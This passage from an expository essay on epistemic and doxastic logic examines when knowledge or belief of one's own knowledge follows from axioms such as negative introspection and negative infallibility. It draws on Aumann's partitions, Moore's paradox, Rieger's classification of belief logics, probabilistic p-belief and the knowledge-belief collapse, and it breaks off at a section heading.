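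Aumann always held that knowledge of everyone's partition is not an extra assumption. His first argument was that a state describes everything relevant, including everyone's partition. If Ann is unsure at some state which of two partitions Bob has, the modeller has left something out and should split that state in two. Moscati objects that this splitting may need an arbitrarily large number of states. Even with two people and one fact that is either true or false, the complete model has as many states as there are real numbers. The number of states alone does not seem a strong reason to reject Aumann's argument.

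Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, raise the more serious objection that Aumann's argument does not show that a complete model exists. They describe two models, each with three people, and every finite sentence about who knows what has the same truth value in both. In one model, the third person knows that a certain fact is not common knowledge between the other two, meaning that some statement in the series "both know it, both know that both know it, …" is false. In the other, she does not know this. As with Ann's remainders, the finite pieces leave open something that all of them together would settle. A richer language distinguishes these two models, but Aviad Heifetz showed that for any language there is a similar pair it cannot distinguish. Dekel and Gul add that this may not matter in practice, because a modeller who cares only about a limited depth of knowledge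 can choose a language that covers it.

Aumann later defended the model by comparing it to a code book. A person who uses a code book has to know what each code word stands for, but this does not tell her which message somebody has sent. Similarly, Ann "knows" Bob's knowledge operator if she understands what it means for Bob to know that it will snow, even if she does not know whether he knows it. Aumann put this use of "know" in quotation marks and acknowledged that the formal system does not define it.

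Moscati insists on that last point, and also objects that knowing what it means for Bob to know something would be of little use in a game. To predict what Bob will do, Ann needs to know whether he expects snow. This second objection does not seem to apply to Aumann, because in the passages Moscati quotes, Aumann uses the weaker sense for knowledge of the operator and explicitly distinguishes it from knowing that Bob knows it will snow.

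Moscati reaches Aumann's conclusion differently. He uses two properties of K. Substitutivity, the event form of the replacement of equivalents, says that if two events contain the same states, Ann knows both or neither. Immediacy says that Ann actually knows every event that contains her possibility set, rather than merely being able to work it out. These two properties alone take Ann from "at most 3" to Bob's knowledge. Moscati considers both unrealistic, since a person can know that 17 × 3 is not prime without knowing that 51 is not prime. His argument answers the formal question, but it leaves K further from what people ordinarily mean by knowledge.

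Dekel and Gul think that whether the assumption is reasonable depends on where the information came from. Suppose two oil firms each take one soil sample from a tract, and published experiments have established how samples vary with the amount of oil. Both firms understand this procedure, so each can know what the other might have learned. When people arrive with opinions already formed, there is no such procedure, and the modeller has to invent states to represent what they think about each other. If Ann and Bob both know some fact but neither knows whether the other does, Dekel and Gul's model has four states, and the fact is false in one of them. Ann and Bob both know that this state is not the actual one, and the model includes it only to represent what each thinks the other may regard as possible.

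Fukuda (2021), in *Are the Players in an Interactive Belief Model Meta-certain of the Model*, formalizes the question using the map that assigns to each state the list of events an agent believes there. She is certain of this map if, at every state, she believes the true facts about what is on her list and what is not. Certainty about what is on the list is positive introspection, and certainty about what is missing from it is negative introspection. Fukuda proves that, for an agent who obeys truth, certainty of her own map is equivalent to negative introspection, because truth and negative introspection together imply positive introspection.

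Certainty of someone else's map is much more demanding. In Moscati's example, if the number is 1, Bob knows that it is at most 2, but Ann does not know that he knows this, because he would not know it if the number were 2. So she is not certain of Bob's map in Fukuda's sense. She can still treat "Bob knows that the number is at most 4" and "the number is at most 3" as the same event. They coincide at every state, so the event that they coincide is Ω, which she always knows.

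The introspection axioms are therefore enough for Ann to know which events she knows and which she does not. This holds at every integer in the remainder example, although she has no partition there.

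## A believer who thinks she does not believe: the derivation without truth

Ann's knowledge of remainders did not come from a partition, but everything she knew was true, so Aumann's derivation still applied. Caie's *Doxastic Logic* describes KD45 as the logic that work on idealized belief usually assumes. Because beliefs can be false, KD45 has to list positive introspection as a separate axiom. A person can have consistent beliefs and always notice when she does not believe something, yet still believe something without believing that she believes it.

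### Convinced, but apparently undecided

Take three states, w, a and b. The train has left at w and at a, but not at b. At a and b Ann is undecided, so she regards both a and b as possible. At w she is convinced that the train has left, but she thinks that she is undecided about it. Only a fits both of these beliefs, so it is the only state she regards as possible at w:

P(w) = {a}, P(a) = P(b) = {a, b}.

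Three states give eight events:

| E | BE | B¬BE | BBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | ∅ | Ω | ∅ |
| {w} | ∅ | Ω | ∅ |
| {a} | {w} | Ω | ∅ |
| {b} | ∅ | Ω | ∅ |
| {w, a} | {w} | Ω | ∅ |
| {w, b} | ∅ | Ω | ∅ |
| {a, b} | Ω | ∅ | Ω |
| Ω | Ω | ∅ | Ω |

Consistency holds because no possibility set is empty. Negative introspection holds because, in every row, the third column contains all the states missing from the second.

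Positive introspection fails for E = {a}. Ann believes E only at w, so BE is {w}. She does not believe {w} at any state, so BBE, the event that she believes that she believes E, is empty. The event that she does not believe E is {a, b}, which she believes at every state. So at w she believes E and also believes that she does not believe E.

The row for {w, a}, the event that the train has left, is the same as the row for {a}. At w, Ann believes both events and thinks she believes neither, although {a} is false there and {w, a} is true. So the trouble can arise even when what she believes is true.

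If negative introspection holds, a model needs at least three states for Ann to believe E without believing that she does. Suppose this happens at ω. Then at ω she regards as possible some state x where she does not believe E, and at x she regards as possible some state y outside E. She believes E at ω but not at x, so ω and x are different states. Since she believes E at ω, P(ω) lies inside E, so it contains x but not y, and x and y are different too. If y were ω, then ω would be in P(x), and the Euclidean property would give P(x) ⊆ P(ω). That would put y in P(ω), which is a contradiction, so y is also different from ω.

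### The line that fails

Aumann's derivation starts from K¬KE ⊆ ¬KE, the truth axiom applied to the event that Ann does not know E. The corresponding line for belief is

B¬BE ⊆ ¬BE.

Negative infallibility is the condition that if Ann believes that she does not believe E, she is right. Rieger (2015), in *Moore's Paradox, Introspection and Doxastic Logic*, treats it as an axiom in its own right. It fails at w for the event that the train has left, because B¬BE is Ω while ¬BE is only {a, b}. Consistency cannot replace it, because Ann's beliefs at w that the train has left and that she does not believe it has are consistent with each other. Both are true at a.

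Consistency and negative introspection do give the converse of positive introspection, BBE ⊆ BE. Suppose Ann believes that she believes E. By consistency, she does not also believe that she does not believe E. But if she did not believe E, negative introspection would make her believe exactly that. So she does believe E. In symbols,

BBE ⊆ ¬B¬BE ⊆ BE.

Ann can therefore have a belief without believing that she has it, but she cannot believe that she has a belief she lacks. This follows from her possibility sets. If x and y are both possible at ω, the Euclidean property makes each of them possible at the other. Applying the property again gives P(x) ⊆ P(y) and P(y) ⊆ P(x). So all the states in P(ω) have the same possibility set, which we call Q, and P(ω) lies inside Q. Ann believes E when P(ω) ⊆ E, and believes that she believes E when Q ⊆ E. If Q is larger than P(ω), she has ruled out more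 than she thinks she has, as at w, where P(w) is {a} and Q is {a, b}.

### The exact repair

Let B obey consistency, negative introspection and monotonicity. Then positive introspection holds if and only if negative infallibility holds.

Assume positive introspection first, and suppose Ann believes that she does not believe E. If she did believe E, she would also believe that she believes it. She would then believe both BE and its complement, which would violate consistency. So she does not believe E, and negative infallibility holds.

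If we now assume negative infallibility, then together with negative introspection it gives the equality ¬BE = B¬BE. The rest of Aumann's derivation then holds with B in place of K, giving BE = BBE.

Negative introspection means that whenever Ann lacks a belief, she believes that she lacks it. Negative infallibility is the converse, that whenever she believes she lacks a belief, she does lack it. The derivation needs both axioms but, as the example of the lying informant showed, it does not need Ann to be right about the die.

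Neither half of the proof used monotonicity. The equality ¬BE = B¬BE is a claim about every state, so the proof assumes that Ann is accurate about her non-beliefs everywhere. If we ask about only a single state and assume monotonicity, accuracy at that state is enough.

Suppose that at ω Ann believes E and does not believe that she doesn't believe E. Negative introspection, applied to ¬BE, puts ω in B¬B¬BE. Applied to E, it gives ¬B¬BE ⊆ BE. Ann believes the smaller event at ω, so by monotonicity she also believes the larger one, and ω is in BBE. We assume nothing about whether her beliefs are accurate at other states.

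Without monotonicity, a mistake Ann would make elsewhere can spoil her introspection here. Suppose a number is 1, 2 or 3, and her beliefs are as follows:

| Number | Events Ann believes |
|---|---|
| 1 | {1}, {1, 3}, Ω |
| 2 | {3}, {1, 3}, {2, 3}, Ω |
| 3 | {3}, {2, 3}, Ω |

Consistency and negative introspection hold throughout, and everything she believes at 1 is true. At both 1 and 2 she believes that the number is odd, so {1, 2} is the event that she believes this. But at 1 she believes {1} and not {1, 2}, so she does not believe that she believes the number is odd. The problem comes from state 2, where she thinks the number is 3 and also thinks that she does not believe it is odd. If she inferred {1, 2} from {1}, her error at 2 would not matter at 1.

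### Moore's paradox

In the 1940s the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that "It's raining, but I don't believe it" is absurd to say, although it could easily be true. Páez, in *Moore's Paradox and the Logic of Belief*, notes that the absurdity disappears with a change of person ("but he doesn't believe it") or of tense ("but I didn't believe it"). Philosophers call Moore's example the omissive version of the paradox, and the commissive version is "It's raining, and I believe that it isn't."

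At w Ann believes the omissive Moorean claim that the train has left and she does not believe it has left. The event that the train has left is {w, a}, and the event that she does not believe it has left is {a, b}. Their intersection is {a}, which she believes at w. The claim must be false at w, because believing the conjunction includes believing its first half, which makes the second half false.

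When B comes from possibility sets, believing a conjunction is the same as believing both parts. To hold an omissive Moorean belief is then to believe E and also believe that one does not believe E, which is exactly what negative infallibility rules out.

In 1962 Hintikka explained the paradox by arguing that nobody can consistently believe such a sentence. If Ann believed it, she would believe that she does not believe it is raining, and by positive introspection she would also believe that she does. Keller traces this explanation to negative infallibility, the assumption that nobody can be wrong about what she fails to believe. This assumption is enough for the explanation by itself. Páez keeps Hintikka's explanation but replaces positive introspection with the axiom Bp → ¬B¬Bp, the contrapositive of negative infallibility. On his account, Mary can consistently believe that it is raining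 without believing that she believes it.

In his puzzle book *Forever Undecided* (1988), Raymond Smullyan calls a reasoner "peculiar" if he believes something and also believes that he does not believe it, as Ann does at w. Smullyan doubts that anyone could really be peculiar, though he finds nothing logically impossible in it. He also asks the reader to prove that a peculiar reasoner with positive introspection must be inconsistent, which is the first half of the equivalence above.

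### Rieger's map of the axioms

Rieger starts from KD, the logic that combines consistency with the basic principles that come with possibility sets, and asks how little must be added to exclude Moorean beliefs. He considers five additions: positive and negative introspection (4 and 5), their converses (4c and 5c), and a direct ban on commissive Moorean beliefs (Ncm). Axiom 4c is BBE ⊆ BE, and 5c is negative infallibility. An exclamation mark denotes an introspection axiom together with its converse. Axiom D is redundant beside 4c or 5c because each implies consistency.

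| Logic | Added to KD | Excludes commissive beliefs | Excludes omissive beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| KD | Nothing | No | No |
| KDNcm | The ban on commissive beliefs | Yes | No |
| K4c | BBE ⊆ BE | Yes | No |
| KD5 | Negative introspection | Yes | No |
| K5c | Negative infallibility | Yes | Yes |
| K4c5c | BBE ⊆ BE and negative infallibility | Yes | Yes |
| KD4 | Positive introspection | Yes | Yes |
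| K4! | Positive introspection and its converse | Yes | Yes |
| KD45, K5! | Both introspection axioms | Yes | Yes |

The derivation shows that KD45 and K5! are the same logic, so the ten logics Rieger counts are only nine. K5! contains negative introspection and its converse, negative infallibility. Together these are the equality ¬BE = B¬BE, so K5! also contains positive introspection. It contains consistency too, because an inconsistent Ann would believe everything, including that she does not believe Ω. Since she does believe Ω, this would violate negative infallibility. So every axiom of KD45 is a theorem of K5!. Conversely, positive introspection and consistency give negative infallibility, so every axiom of K5! is a theorem of KD45. Rieger omits the full proof of his count, and the correction does not affect his main results.

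The three-state model belongs in the row for KD5. It also shows that BBE ⊆ BE, which some philosophers have used against Moore's paradox, does not rule out every Moorean belief. Jane Heal proposed a principle of this kind in 1994, and Rieger, following Green and Williams, points out that it deals only with the commissive version of the paradox. Baumann (2017), in *If You Believe You Believe, You Believe*, argues from Moore's paradox that anyone who believes that she believes something does believe it, though she can believe something without believing that she does. Ann fits this description at every state, but at w she still has an omissive Moorean belief.

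Negative infallibility also excludes commissive beliefs. Suppose Ann believes that the train has left and that she believes it has not. She believes all theorems, including the theorem that her beliefs are consistent, so she concludes that she does not believe the train has left. But this conclusion is false, since she does believe it, and negative infallibility rules out false beliefs about what one does not believe.

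### Negative infallibility as a principle of rationality

Rieger finds introspection an unsatisfying explanation of why a rational person should be negatively infallible. To Rieger, weak introspection seems more like bad eyesight than like believing a contradiction, whereas a Moorean belief does seem irrational.

His alternative appeals only to avoiding false belief. He calls a proposition Moorean if it is consistent in KD but cannot be true when the person believes it. He then proves that a logic containing KD excludes belief in every Moorean proposition if and only if it contains negative infallibility. For one direction, suppose φ is Moorean, so that φ implies that Ann does not believe φ. If she believed φ, she would infer, and so believe, that she does not believe φ, and by negative infallibility she would not believe it. For the other direction, a logic without negative infallibility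 has a model in which somebody believes p and also believes that she does not believe p, and so believes the omissive conjunction.

On this view, a Moorean belief is irrational because it guarantees an error. K5c excludes exactly these beliefs and requires neither introspection axiom. Someone whose beliefs are all true satisfies negative infallibility, however poor her introspection is.

Barnett, in *Self-Knowledge Requirements and Moore's Paradox*, denies that rationality requires people to avoid such guaranteed errors. Suppose that having beliefs depends on a working cortex. A patient who knows no neuroscience could still rationally believe a doctor who told her that her cortex had stopped working, although anyone who believes this about herself is wrong. In another of Barnett's examples, an Oracle who has always been right tells Sylvie that she will not now come to believe any new conjunctions.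 Sylvie has excellent reason to believe that the Oracle predicted this and that the prediction is true. But if she believes both in a single conjunction, that conjunction is new, so the prediction is false. Barnett thinks that she should believe it anyway, because her question is whether the conjunction is true, and her evidence supports both halves.

Barnett says the same about an ideally rational person who lacks introspection. This person believes that it will rain, but has strong, misleading evidence from her own behaviour that she does not. She can then rationally believe "It will rain, but I don't believe it will." To explain why asserting this would still be absurd, Barnett compares assertion to marking a statement as true in an exam with heavy penalties for mistakes. Marking the Moorean statement as true would give the person evidence that she believes it will rain, and so evidence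 that the statement is false. The absurdity of asserting such statements therefore does not show that believing them is irrational.

These cases do not refute Rieger's theorem, because his definition covers only propositions that KD itself makes false when believed, and cortexes and oracles are not part of KD. But they do weaken the norm that is supposed to make the theorem matter. Rieger acknowledges a related worry. Someone who writes a long book may have good evidence for each sentence and still be sure that at least one is wrong, so it can apparently be reasonable to hold a set of beliefs that is certain to include an error. His argument that rationality requires negative infallibility is therefore suggestive but far from secure. The equivalence with positive introspection does not depend on that argument, because it holds whether a person is accurate about her non-beliefs because she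 is rational or for some other reason.

One such reason comes from how people find out what they believe. *Knowing That One Believes Without Knowing That One Knows* (Tarnowski 2026) notes that epistemologists now commonly reject introspection principles, but defends positive introspection for belief using a rule proposed by Alex Byrne: if p, believe that you believe p. To apply the rule, Ann has to use p as a premise, so she must already believe p. Her new belief about herself is therefore true even if p is false. At w she could start from "the train has left" and conclude that she believes it has left. To stay consistent, she would then have to give up the belief that she is undecided.

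The same equivalence bears on having justification to believe something, which is not itself belief and is possible even when the thing is false. *Moore's Paradox and the Accessibility of Justification* (Smithies 2012) defends two principles. A person has justification to believe p if and only if she has justification to believe that she has it, and she lacks justification to believe p if and only if she has justification to believe that she lacks it. Smithies splits these into four conditionals and uses Moorean sentences to argue for each. The derivation makes half of this work unnecessary, because the second principle has the form ¬BE = B¬BE and so implies the first, provided that justification to believe a proposition carries over to its equivalents. This proviso seems reasonable for the idealized justification Smithies has in mind, which ignores limits on what a person is able to believe.

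### Believing that one's beliefs are true

Rieger's main complaint about KD45 concerns negative introspection, the other premise of the derivation. Given monotonicity, negative introspection implies that Ann believes, for every event E, that if she believes E then E is true. This conditional is the event ¬BE ∪ E. If she believes E, then by monotonicity she believes the larger event ¬BE ∪ E. If she does not believe E, then by negative introspection she believes ¬BE, and so she also believes ¬BE ∪ E. Smullyan calls a reasoner with all these beliefs "conceited".

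Rieger objects that an ideal believer is fallible and ought to be aware of it. He adds a formal point from Peter Milne, that a logic of belief should not commit people to believing something that is not itself a theorem. KD45 violates this requirement because "she believes that if she believes p, then p" is a theorem, but "if she believes p, then p" is not. KD5 also violates it, but K5c does not.

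Smullyan's puzzles show how conceit can lead a reasoner to a false belief about what she believes. Suppose an informant Ann trusts tells her that the train has left if and only if she does not believe that it has. Ann takes her beliefs to be true, so she reasons that if she believed the train had left, it would have left. But then, by the informant's statement, she would not believe it. She concludes that she does not believe it, and hence that the train has left. She now believes that the train has left and also believes that she does not believe it, as she does at w. If she also had positive introspection, accepting the informant's statement would make her beliefs inconsistent.

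How objectionable conceit is depends on its form. Steinsvold (2020), in *Some Formal Semantics for Epistemic Modesty*, distinguishes believing of each belief that it is true from believing that all of one's beliefs are true. The first is hard to object to. If Ann believes that the train has left, she can hardly doubt that this belief is correct. If she does not believe it, the conditional "if I believe the train has left, then it has" does not commit her to anything about the train. Believing that all one's beliefs are true is immodest, given how often people turn out to be wrong.

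In a model with possibility sets, however, the first leads to the second. By the Euclidean property, every state Ann regards as possible belongs to its own possibility set, so all her beliefs are true at each of those states. At w she regards only a as possible, so she is certain that she has no false beliefs, although her belief in {a} is false. If consistency also holds, she can never believe that some of her beliefs are false.

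Steinsvold shows that this does not follow from KD45. One of his two proposals keeps possibility sets and reinterprets the word "some" in "some of my beliefs". The other uses infinitely many states, and the person believes an event when it holds at all but finitely many of them. An example is a lottery with a ticket for every whole number and exactly one winner. Ann believes of each ticket that it will lose, so one of her beliefs is false whichever ticket wins. She therefore has a false belief at every state, and she believes that she has one. Yet all the axioms of KD45 hold, and she still believes of each of her beliefs that it is true. She has no possibility set, because no state belongs to every event she believes.

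The objection is therefore strongest against models with possibility sets, which include all the finite ones that obey KD45. In these models, negative introspection commits a fallible person to thinking herself infallible. Caie would not regard this as a refutation, because he takes the axioms to describe one idealization among several and sees no single correct logic of ideal belief. Rieger prefers K5c, which keeps negative infallibility and drops negative introspection. This removes the commitment to thinking oneself infallible, but it also removes a premise of the derivation, and positive introspection no longer follows in K5c.

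## A believer with probabilities: the derivation restored

The derivation failed for belief because Ann could wrongly believe that she did not believe something. Game theorists usually describe beliefs with probabilities, and in their standard models Ann can be wrong about trains and dice but not about her own beliefs. So Aumann's derivation works again, even though she can believe each of two events without believing that both hold.

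### Belief as high probability

*Interactive epistemology II* (Aumann 1999) adds probabilities to a partition. As before, Ann's cell at each state determines what she knows, and a probability distribution now gives her degrees of belief. Aumann imposes two conditions. If Ann knows an event, she assigns it probability 1, so she assigns probability 0 to the states outside her cell. If she assigns an event at least a certain probability, she knows that she does, so her distribution is the same at every state in a cell.

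A simple way to satisfy both conditions is to start from a single distribution over all the states, called the prior, and condition it on the cell. The resulting probabilities are Ann's posteriors. Let Pr be the prior and I(ω) her cell at ω, and suppose that every cell has positive probability. Choose a threshold p above zero. Ann believes E at ω if E contains at least a fraction p of the probability of her cell:

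BE = {ω : Pr(E | I(ω)) ≥ p}.

*Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) defines "p-belief" this way, and *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) had earlier used the notion for groups. Certainty is the special case p = 1, which *Common knowledge with probability 1* (Brandenburger and Dekel, 1987) uses as its definition of knowing. *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (van Eijck and Renne, 2014) requires only that the probability exceed a fixed threshold, so that to believe something is to be willing to bet on it at given odds.

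### A fair die and a threshold of 0.6

Somebody rolls a fair die and truthfully tells Ann only whether the number is at most three. Her cells are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. With a threshold of 0.6, she believes the following events:

| Event | Its probability at 1, 2 and 3 | Its probability at 4, 5 and 6 | Where Ann believes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 2/3 | 0 | {1, 2, 3} |
| {2, 3} | 2/3 | 0 | {1, 2, 3} |
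| {2} | 1/3 | 0 | ∅ |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 | 0 | {1, 2, 3} |
| {4, 5, 6} | 0 | 1 | {4, 5, 6} |

Let E be {1, 2}. Ann believes E at 3, where it is false, so the truth axiom fails. Throughout the first cell she believes both E and {2, 3}, but not their overlap, {2}. No possibility set could give her these beliefs, because at 1 she believes {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, and no number belongs to all three.

The equality that Aumann's derivation needs still holds. The event that she does not believe E is {4, 5, 6}, and by the last row she believes that event exactly at 4, 5 and 6, so ¬BE = B¬BE. Likewise, BE is {1, 2, 3}, which she believes exactly at 1, 2 and 3, so BE = BBE. At 3 she falsely believes that the number is 1 or 2, but she is right that she believes it.

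### Why she is right about her own beliefs

Ann's posterior is the same at every state in a cell, so if she believes E at one of them, she believes it at all of them. Each cell therefore lies wholly inside or wholly outside ¬BE. She gives ¬BE probability 1 in the cells inside it, which meets any threshold, and probability 0 in the cells outside it, which meets no threshold above zero. So she believes ¬BE exactly where it is true.

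The rest of the derivation gives BE = BBE, as does applying the same argument directly to BE. Both introspection axioms and negative infallibility hold because her cell determines what she believes. With a threshold of zero, negative infallibility would fail, because she would believe every event everywhere, including the impossible one.

The equality holds even without consistency. With a threshold of 0.3, Ann believes at 1 both that the number is 1, which has probability 1/3, and that it is not, which has probability 2/3. She is still right about which things she believes. Van Eijck and Renne consider only thresholds of at least one half. At all of these, belief obeys consistency, monotonicity and both introspection axioms, but not distributivity. The full logic depends on the threshold, and they have a complete set of axioms only for one half.

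Conjunction fails in general, but it holds when one of the two events is a union of cells. Kajii and Morris (1997), in *Common p-Belief*, prove that for such an event F, Ann believes E ∩ F exactly when F is true and she believes E. When F is ¬BE, this rules out omissive Moorean beliefs, because to believe "E, but I do not believe E" she would have to both believe E and not believe it. Their proof also covers information such as a reading on a continuous scale, where each cell can have probability zero. They treat events that differ only by a set of probability zero as the same event.

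Because Ann's beliefs are not closed under conjunction, she is also more modest. At every state, she believes all three two-number events inside her cell, and one of them is false. The event that she has some false belief is therefore Ω, and she gives it probability 1. Yet for each event E, she believes that if she believes E, then E is true. Steinsvold needed infinitely many lottery tickets to combine these attitudes within KD45, but one die is enough when belief need not be closed under conjunction.

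### Where she can be wrong

With a threshold of 1, Ann can be wrong only at states of probability zero. If a state outside E has positive probability, E does not have all the probability of her cell at that state, so she is not certain of E there. Suppose the die is weighted so that it never lands on 3 but is equally likely to land on 1 or 2. The model still contains the state 3, and at that state Ann is certain that the number is 1 or 2. Morris notes that in this setting the truth axiom for certainty is equivalent to every state having positive probability.

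Halpern (1989), in *The Relationship Between Knowledge, Belief and Certainty*, works out the corresponding logics for a single distribution over the states. The logic of certainty is KD45, and the states where an agent has false beliefs have total probability zero. If every state has positive probability, the logic is S5. Halpern also proves that an agent is certain of every theorem of S5, including the truth axiom. So even in a model with zero-probability states, Ann is certain that whatever she is certain of is true.

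Halpern's model has at most countably many states, and the result about false beliefs changes when we drop that restriction. Suppose somebody draws a number at random from between 0 and 1. Each number has probability zero, so for each number Ann is certain that it is not the one drawn. Each of these beliefs is false with probability zero, but there are uncountably many of them, and one is false whichever number is drawn. Fukuda's proof that probability-1 beliefs are almost surely true applies to each belief separately.

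When the threshold p is below 1, false beliefs also occur at states with positive probability, as at 3 on the fair die. The threshold limits how often any one belief is false, because in a cell where Ann believes E, at most a fraction 1 − p of the cell's probability lies outside E. On the fair die the limit is 0.4, and the chance of error about {1, 2} is 1/3.

### Uncertainty about one's own probabilities

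To recover the failure of positive introspection, we let Ann's probabilities differ between states she regards as possible. The states are again w, a and b, and the train is gone at w and a. At both a and b, she assigns probability one half to a and one half to b. At w, she assigns probability 1 to a.

With any threshold above one half, including 1, positive introspection fails for {a}, as it did in the earlier three-state countermodel. At w, Ann is certain of {a} and also certain that she gives it a probability of only one half.

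With a threshold of one half or less, negative introspection fails, though positive introspection holds. Ann now believes {b} at a and b but not at w, so the event that she does not believe {b} is {w}. She gives {w} probability zero at every state, so at w she does not believe that she does not believe {b}.

*On the Triviality of High-Order Probabilistic Beliefs* (Samet 1997) identifies the finite models in which this kind of uncertainty never arises. States at which Ann has the same distribution form a group. She is certain of her own probabilities at every state if and only if each distribution gives probability 1 to its own group. In the example the groups are {w} and {a, b}, and the condition fails at w, where she gives {w} probability zero.

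Samet shows that being certain of one's own probabilities, which looks like positive introspection, also gives a form of negative introspection. If Ann does not give E probability p, she gives it some other probability q. She is certain that she gives it q, and so is certain that she does not give it p. This argument does not work for all-or-nothing belief, because failing to believe E does not amount to having some other belief.

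Fukuda traces the difference to additivity, the rule that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up. Suppose that whenever Ann gives an event probability at least r, she is certain that she does. If she gives E probability q < p, then she gives ¬E probability 1 − q. She is therefore certain that she gives ¬E at least 1 − q, and so that she gives E at most q. This makes her certain that she does not p-believe E. If her degrees of belief were not additive, she could give low values to both E and ¬E, and the argument would fail.

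According to Samet, the philosophers Brian Skyrms and Richard Jeffrey do not require people to be certain of their own probabilities. They require only averaging, which means Ann's probability for E must equal the average of the probabilities she thinks she might have, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Averaging rules out the beliefs at w, because there Ann is certain that her probability for {a} is one half, when it is 1.

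An example from Brandenburger and Dekel satisfies averaging. States 1, 2 and 3 have prior probabilities of one half, one half and zero. Somebody tells Ann the actual state. She accepts the message at 1 and 2, but at 3 she ignores it and keeps her prior. So at 3 she gives probability one half to being certain of {1} and one half to being certain of {2}. Her certainties satisfy positive introspection but not negative introspection. At 3 she is not certain of {1}, but she gives probability of only one half to {2, 3}, the event that she is not certain of it. Brandenburger and Dekel exclude such cases with a condition called properness, which requires a person to give probability one to any cell she learns she is in, even if its prior probability was zero.

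Samet proves that if averaging holds throughout a model, Ann is always certain that she is certain of her own probabilities, though she may be mistaken, as she is at 3. This is enough for positive introspection at probability 1 but not at lower thresholds. Suppose Ann thinks her probability that the train has left is equally likely to be 1 or 0.2. By averaging, her probability is 0.6. With a threshold of 0.6, she believes that the train has left, but she gives only probability 0.5 to her believing it.

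### Taking posteriors to be known to their owner

A modeller who takes posteriors to be known to their owner therefore assumes that Ann can be unsure of the number on the die but never of how confident she is about it. This assumption plays the role that the truth axiom played in the original derivation. It is easy to overlook because conditioning on a cell builds it into the model. The die example doesn't show that an ordinary person with uncertain opinions has positive introspection, because the model gives Ann perfect access to her opinions from the start.

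Aumann considers the assumption unavoidable, writing that a player necessarily knows her own probabilities absolutely, not merely with probability 1. A weaker assumption is enough for the derivation. If at every state Ann gives probability 1 to the set of states where she has the same distribution as at that state, then she gives BE probability 1 where BE holds and 0 elsewhere, and the equality follows.

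But Ann must be certain of her own probabilities at every state, not just at almost every state. In the example with w, a and b, suppose we require the prior to be the average of the posteriors, weighted by the prior itself. No posterior gives w any probability, so w has prior probability zero. The states where Ann is certain of her own probabilities then have total prior probability 1, but positive introspection still fails at w.

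Fukuda combines this requirement on the prior with two others. Ann must give probability 1 to her possibility set P(ω), and whenever she gives an event probability at least p, she must believe, in the all-or-nothing sense, that she does. Fukuda shows that if there are countably many states and each has positive prior probability, the possibility sets must then form a partition, even if the modeller assumes nothing else about them.

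To see why, let G be the set of states where Ann has the same posterior as at ω. The condition on beliefs about her own probabilities implies that P(ω) is contained in G. Her posterior at states in G gives P(ω) probability 1, so it gives probability 0 to the states in G outside P(ω). Her posterior at any state outside G gives probability 1 to the set of states that share it, which doesn't overlap G, so it gives G probability 0. The prior is an average of these posteriors, so it also gives probability 0 to the states in G outside P(ω). Every state has positive prior probability, so no such states exist, and P(ω) = G.

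All-or-nothing belief and certainty then coincide, and both obey S5. By adding probabilities, a modeller might accidentally rule out the false beliefs or unnoticed ignorance she set out to study. To keep either of them in the all-or-nothing sense, she has to include states of prior probability zero or give up one of Fukuda's conditions.

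## A person who wrongly thinks she knows: knowledge and belief together

Aucher (2014), in *Principles of Knowledge, Belief and Conditional Belief*, gives the example of a professor who is certain that a colleague's seminar is on Thursday when it is on Tuesday. She does not know that it is on Thursday, because it is not. If her knowledge obeys negative introspection, she also knows that she does not know it. But people who are certain of something usually think they know it, so it would be strange to credit her with knowing that she does not.

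To turn this oddity into an argument, we need both K and B in one model, with principles that connect them.

### How belief collapses into knowledge

Two connecting principles matter most. The first is that knowledge implies belief:

KE ⊆ BE.

The other is that certainty feels like knowledge, so that whoever believes E believes that she knows E:

BE ⊆ BKE.

This second principle is plausible only for a strong kind of belief. In *Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief*, Bjorndahl and Özgün (2016) contrast a person who believes, without being sure, that Mary is in her office with a person who believes that nothing travels faster than light. Only the second person is likely to think that she knows.

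Add negative introspection for K and consistency for B, and suppose that Ann believes E without knowing it. By negative introspection, she knows that she does not know E. Knowledge implies belief, so she also believes that she does not know E. But she believes E, and she believes that she knows whatever she believes, so she believes that she knows E. She therefore believes both KE and its complement, which violates consistency.

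So Ann knows everything she believes (BE ⊆ KE), and her knowledge and belief are the same. If K also obeys truth, she has no false beliefs. The argument doesn't use monotonicity or positive introspection, and it uses truth only for this last step.

Halpern, in *Should Knowledge Entail Belief?* (1996), traces the argument to Wolfgang Lenzen's work of 1978, and says that Hector Levesque and, separately, Philippe Lamarre and Yoav Shoham later revived it. Part of it works even if certainty does not feel like knowledge. If Ann does not know E, she believes that she does not know it, so by consistency she does not believe that she knows it. Hence

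BKE ⊆ KE,

which means that she is never wrong when she thinks she knows something. Frans Voorbraak drew attention to this consequence, and Wiśniewski (2025), in *Doxastic Arrogance Paradox*, calls it by its usual name, the Paradox of the Perfect Believer.

### Four models with a false belief

Wiebe van der Hoek proved in 1993 that the full collapse needs all four premises. We can check this with two states. At α the train is still at the platform, and at β it has left. In each row of the table, one premise fails and the other three hold.

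| Premise that fails | States her knowledge leaves open at α | States her knowledge leaves open at β | States her beliefs leave open at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty feels like knowledge | α, β | α, β | β |
| Negative introspection for knowledge | α, β | β | β |
| Knowledge implies belief | α | β | β |
| Consistency of belief | α, β | α, β | None |

In every row Ann's knowledge obeys truth, and at α she falsely believes {β}, the event that the train has left.

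The first row is the usual way to combine a partition with fallible beliefs. Ann's knowledge partition has a single cell, {α, β}, so she never knows {β}, and K{β} is empty. The event that she does not know {β} is therefore Ω, which she both knows and believes at every state. She also believes {β} at every state, so B{β} is Ω. But she never believes that she knows {β}, because that would mean believing the empty event, so BK{β} is empty. The principle that certainty feels like knowledge therefore fails.

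The same thing happens in any partition model where knowledge implies belief and Ann's beliefs rule out part of her cell. Let E be the set of states her beliefs leave open. She believes E, but she does not know it anywhere in the cell, so she does not believe that she knows it.

The fourth row is of little interest because Ann believes everything there. The other three correspond to replies that people have given to the collapse.

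### Certainty that does not feel like knowledge

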